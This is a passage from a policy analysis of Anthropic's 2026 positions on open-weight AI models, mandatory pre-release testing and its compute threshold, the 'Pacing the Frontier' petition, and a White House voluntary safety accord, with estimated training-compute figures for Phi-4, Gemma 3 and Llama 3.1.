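A more awkward comparison than The Next Web's is with Amodei's essay of 10 June, which said the government should be able to have an unsafe model's release "blocked or reversed". Two days later the government in effect reversed the release of Anthropic's own model, Fable. The order differed from his proposal in important ways, because it depended on users' nationality and did not rest on a published independent evaluation. Anthropic's framework suggests protections such as making the agency go to court and holding equally capable models to the same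 standard. Under the second, officials could not easily have restricted Fable while leaving a comparable OpenAI model alone. Still, the episode shows what can go wrong when a government has power over individual models, and OpenAI and Google had reason to worry about it too.

### Could mandatory testing act as a ban?

In the framework, Anthropic proposes covering developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

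A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. It gives these results for three well-known open-weight models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | 14 billion | About 10 trillion | 0.08 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Google's Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 0.23 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

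Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters for each token, would exceed the threshold if Meta had trained it on more than about 40 trillion tokens. The threshold therefore exempts the small models that most signatories publish. It would cover Llama 3.1, a 2024 model now far behind the frontier, unless the annual review that Anthropic proposes had raised the threshold.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, especially for distilled models. If a developer would normally need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some dangerous ability, but distillation cuts this by three-quarters, the new model takes only 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and falls below the threshold. Anthropic expects the computing power needed to build dangerous models to fall, and suggests that a capability test may have to replace the threshold. The condition on company size would also exempt a lab that spent $900 million on research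 and earned little, however dangerous its model was. That doesn't fit Amodei's call in July to test "all sufficiently capable models".

Covered models could get different results on the same test depending on whether they are open or closed. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act if an evaluator found that a developer's models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards in place. If an open and a closed model were equally able to help with a biological weapon, the closed one might pass because its developer filters requests and watches for suspicious accounts. The open one has no such protection once downloaded, and users can train away its refusals. If it failed for that reason, the rule would forbid its developer from publishing the weights but allow the closed model's developer to sell access.

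So mandatory testing could act as a ban on some open-weight models, even though Anthropic opposes a ban on the category. That might be justified if the danger were real, since the two models would then differ materially. The testing requirement would also not block the great majority of open models. But developers who publish near the frontier are right to see it as a threat, and Amodei doesn't acknowledge this. He says only that tests should establish whether open models carry more risk and whether anyone can reduce it.

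The June framework would also need changes to work for open weights. Under it, developers would publish test results when they deploy a model and engage an outside evaluator "regularly", but it doesn't clearly require the evaluator to finish before each release. Its strongest remedy is an order to restrict a model already in use, which works for a closed model but comes too late once weights are published. A rule that covered open weights would therefore need a check before release, as Amodei's July statement proposes.

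Chinese models pose the same problem here as they do for Hassabis's plan for a standards body, because people could still download an untested model from a foreign website. The American government could forbid companies to use or host it, but Amodei has explained why that wouldn't stop an attacker. Unless China agrees to test its own models, the rule would either do nothing about them or become the kind of ban he considers useless.

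Amodei wrote that mandatory testing was "close to a consensus" and that the Trump administration had moved towards it. A week later, however, the administration left open models out of its voluntary framework. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that even for closed models, officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

### The petition, the White House accord and the share sale

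On 28 July, the day after his statement, Amodei signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, employees of AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning to slow down AI that develops better AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools are for use if a slowdown becomes necessary. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

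Many of these people work for companies that had just signed the open-weights letter. The two texts are compatible, but following both would be hard near the frontier. If the leading labs agreed to stop training for six months, anyone with the weights of a recent frontier model could keep improving it. Monitoring everyone who had downloaded the weights would be harder than monitoring a few large data centres.

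The petition fits what Anthropic had already said. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported on 4 June that the company wanted a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of frontier models. But like the open-weights letter, the petition calls for government action and binds no company. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He also takes the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, the process the petition's signers want to be able to slow.

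On 29 September Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The other five had all signed the July letter. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the White House said the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

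Anthropic signed the accord even though it is much weaker than what the company had asked for in June. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves", whereas Anthropic had wanted an agency that could seek penalties and block models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says Washington was considering giving the accord legal force, so Anthropic may have seen it as a first step. It may also have wanted better relations with the administration after the dispute over Fable. Either way, its decision to sign makes it less likely that it refused the July letter merely because the letter didn't ask for testing, and more likely that Amodei objected to what the letter says about safety.

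### Anthropic's answers to the four questions

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Does it oppose a ban? | Yes, on Chinese models too |
| What weights does it release? | None for its Claude models |
| Does it support mandatory tests that cover open models? | Yes, for sufficiently capable ones, with a power to block release |
| How should the law treat distillation? | Allow ordinary use and deter large-scale copying of closed models |

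Anthropic's answer about a ban is clearer than OpenAI's, because Amodei named Chinese models and gave reasons. Its answer on distillation is less complete. Anthropic's February accusation covered breaches of its terms of service, but Amodei asked only for "policy interventions", without saying what they should be or whether they should apply to an American cloud company that hosts a distilled model. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that he admitted enforcement is "challenging", because a company often can't identify the accounts until much of the copying is done. Mishcon de Reya expects contract law to offer the best claim in most cases, but points out that terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them.

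Anthropic does publish other kinds of work. In 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol, a free standard for connecting AI models to other software. A year later it gave the standard to a fund run by the Linux Foundation, one of the letter's first signatories. Anthropic lost little by sharing it, since a common standard makes Claude easier to use.

Anthropic's old models would be a better test of what Amodei says. Claude 2, from 2023, is far weaker than many models that anyone can already download, so publishing it would add little danger. By Amodei's definition, it would be a public good. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to publish them. It may fear revealing its training methods, or see no benefit in releasing an obsolete model. xAI released its old Grok models despite similar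 drawbacks, and safety poorly explains why Anthropic has not done the same.
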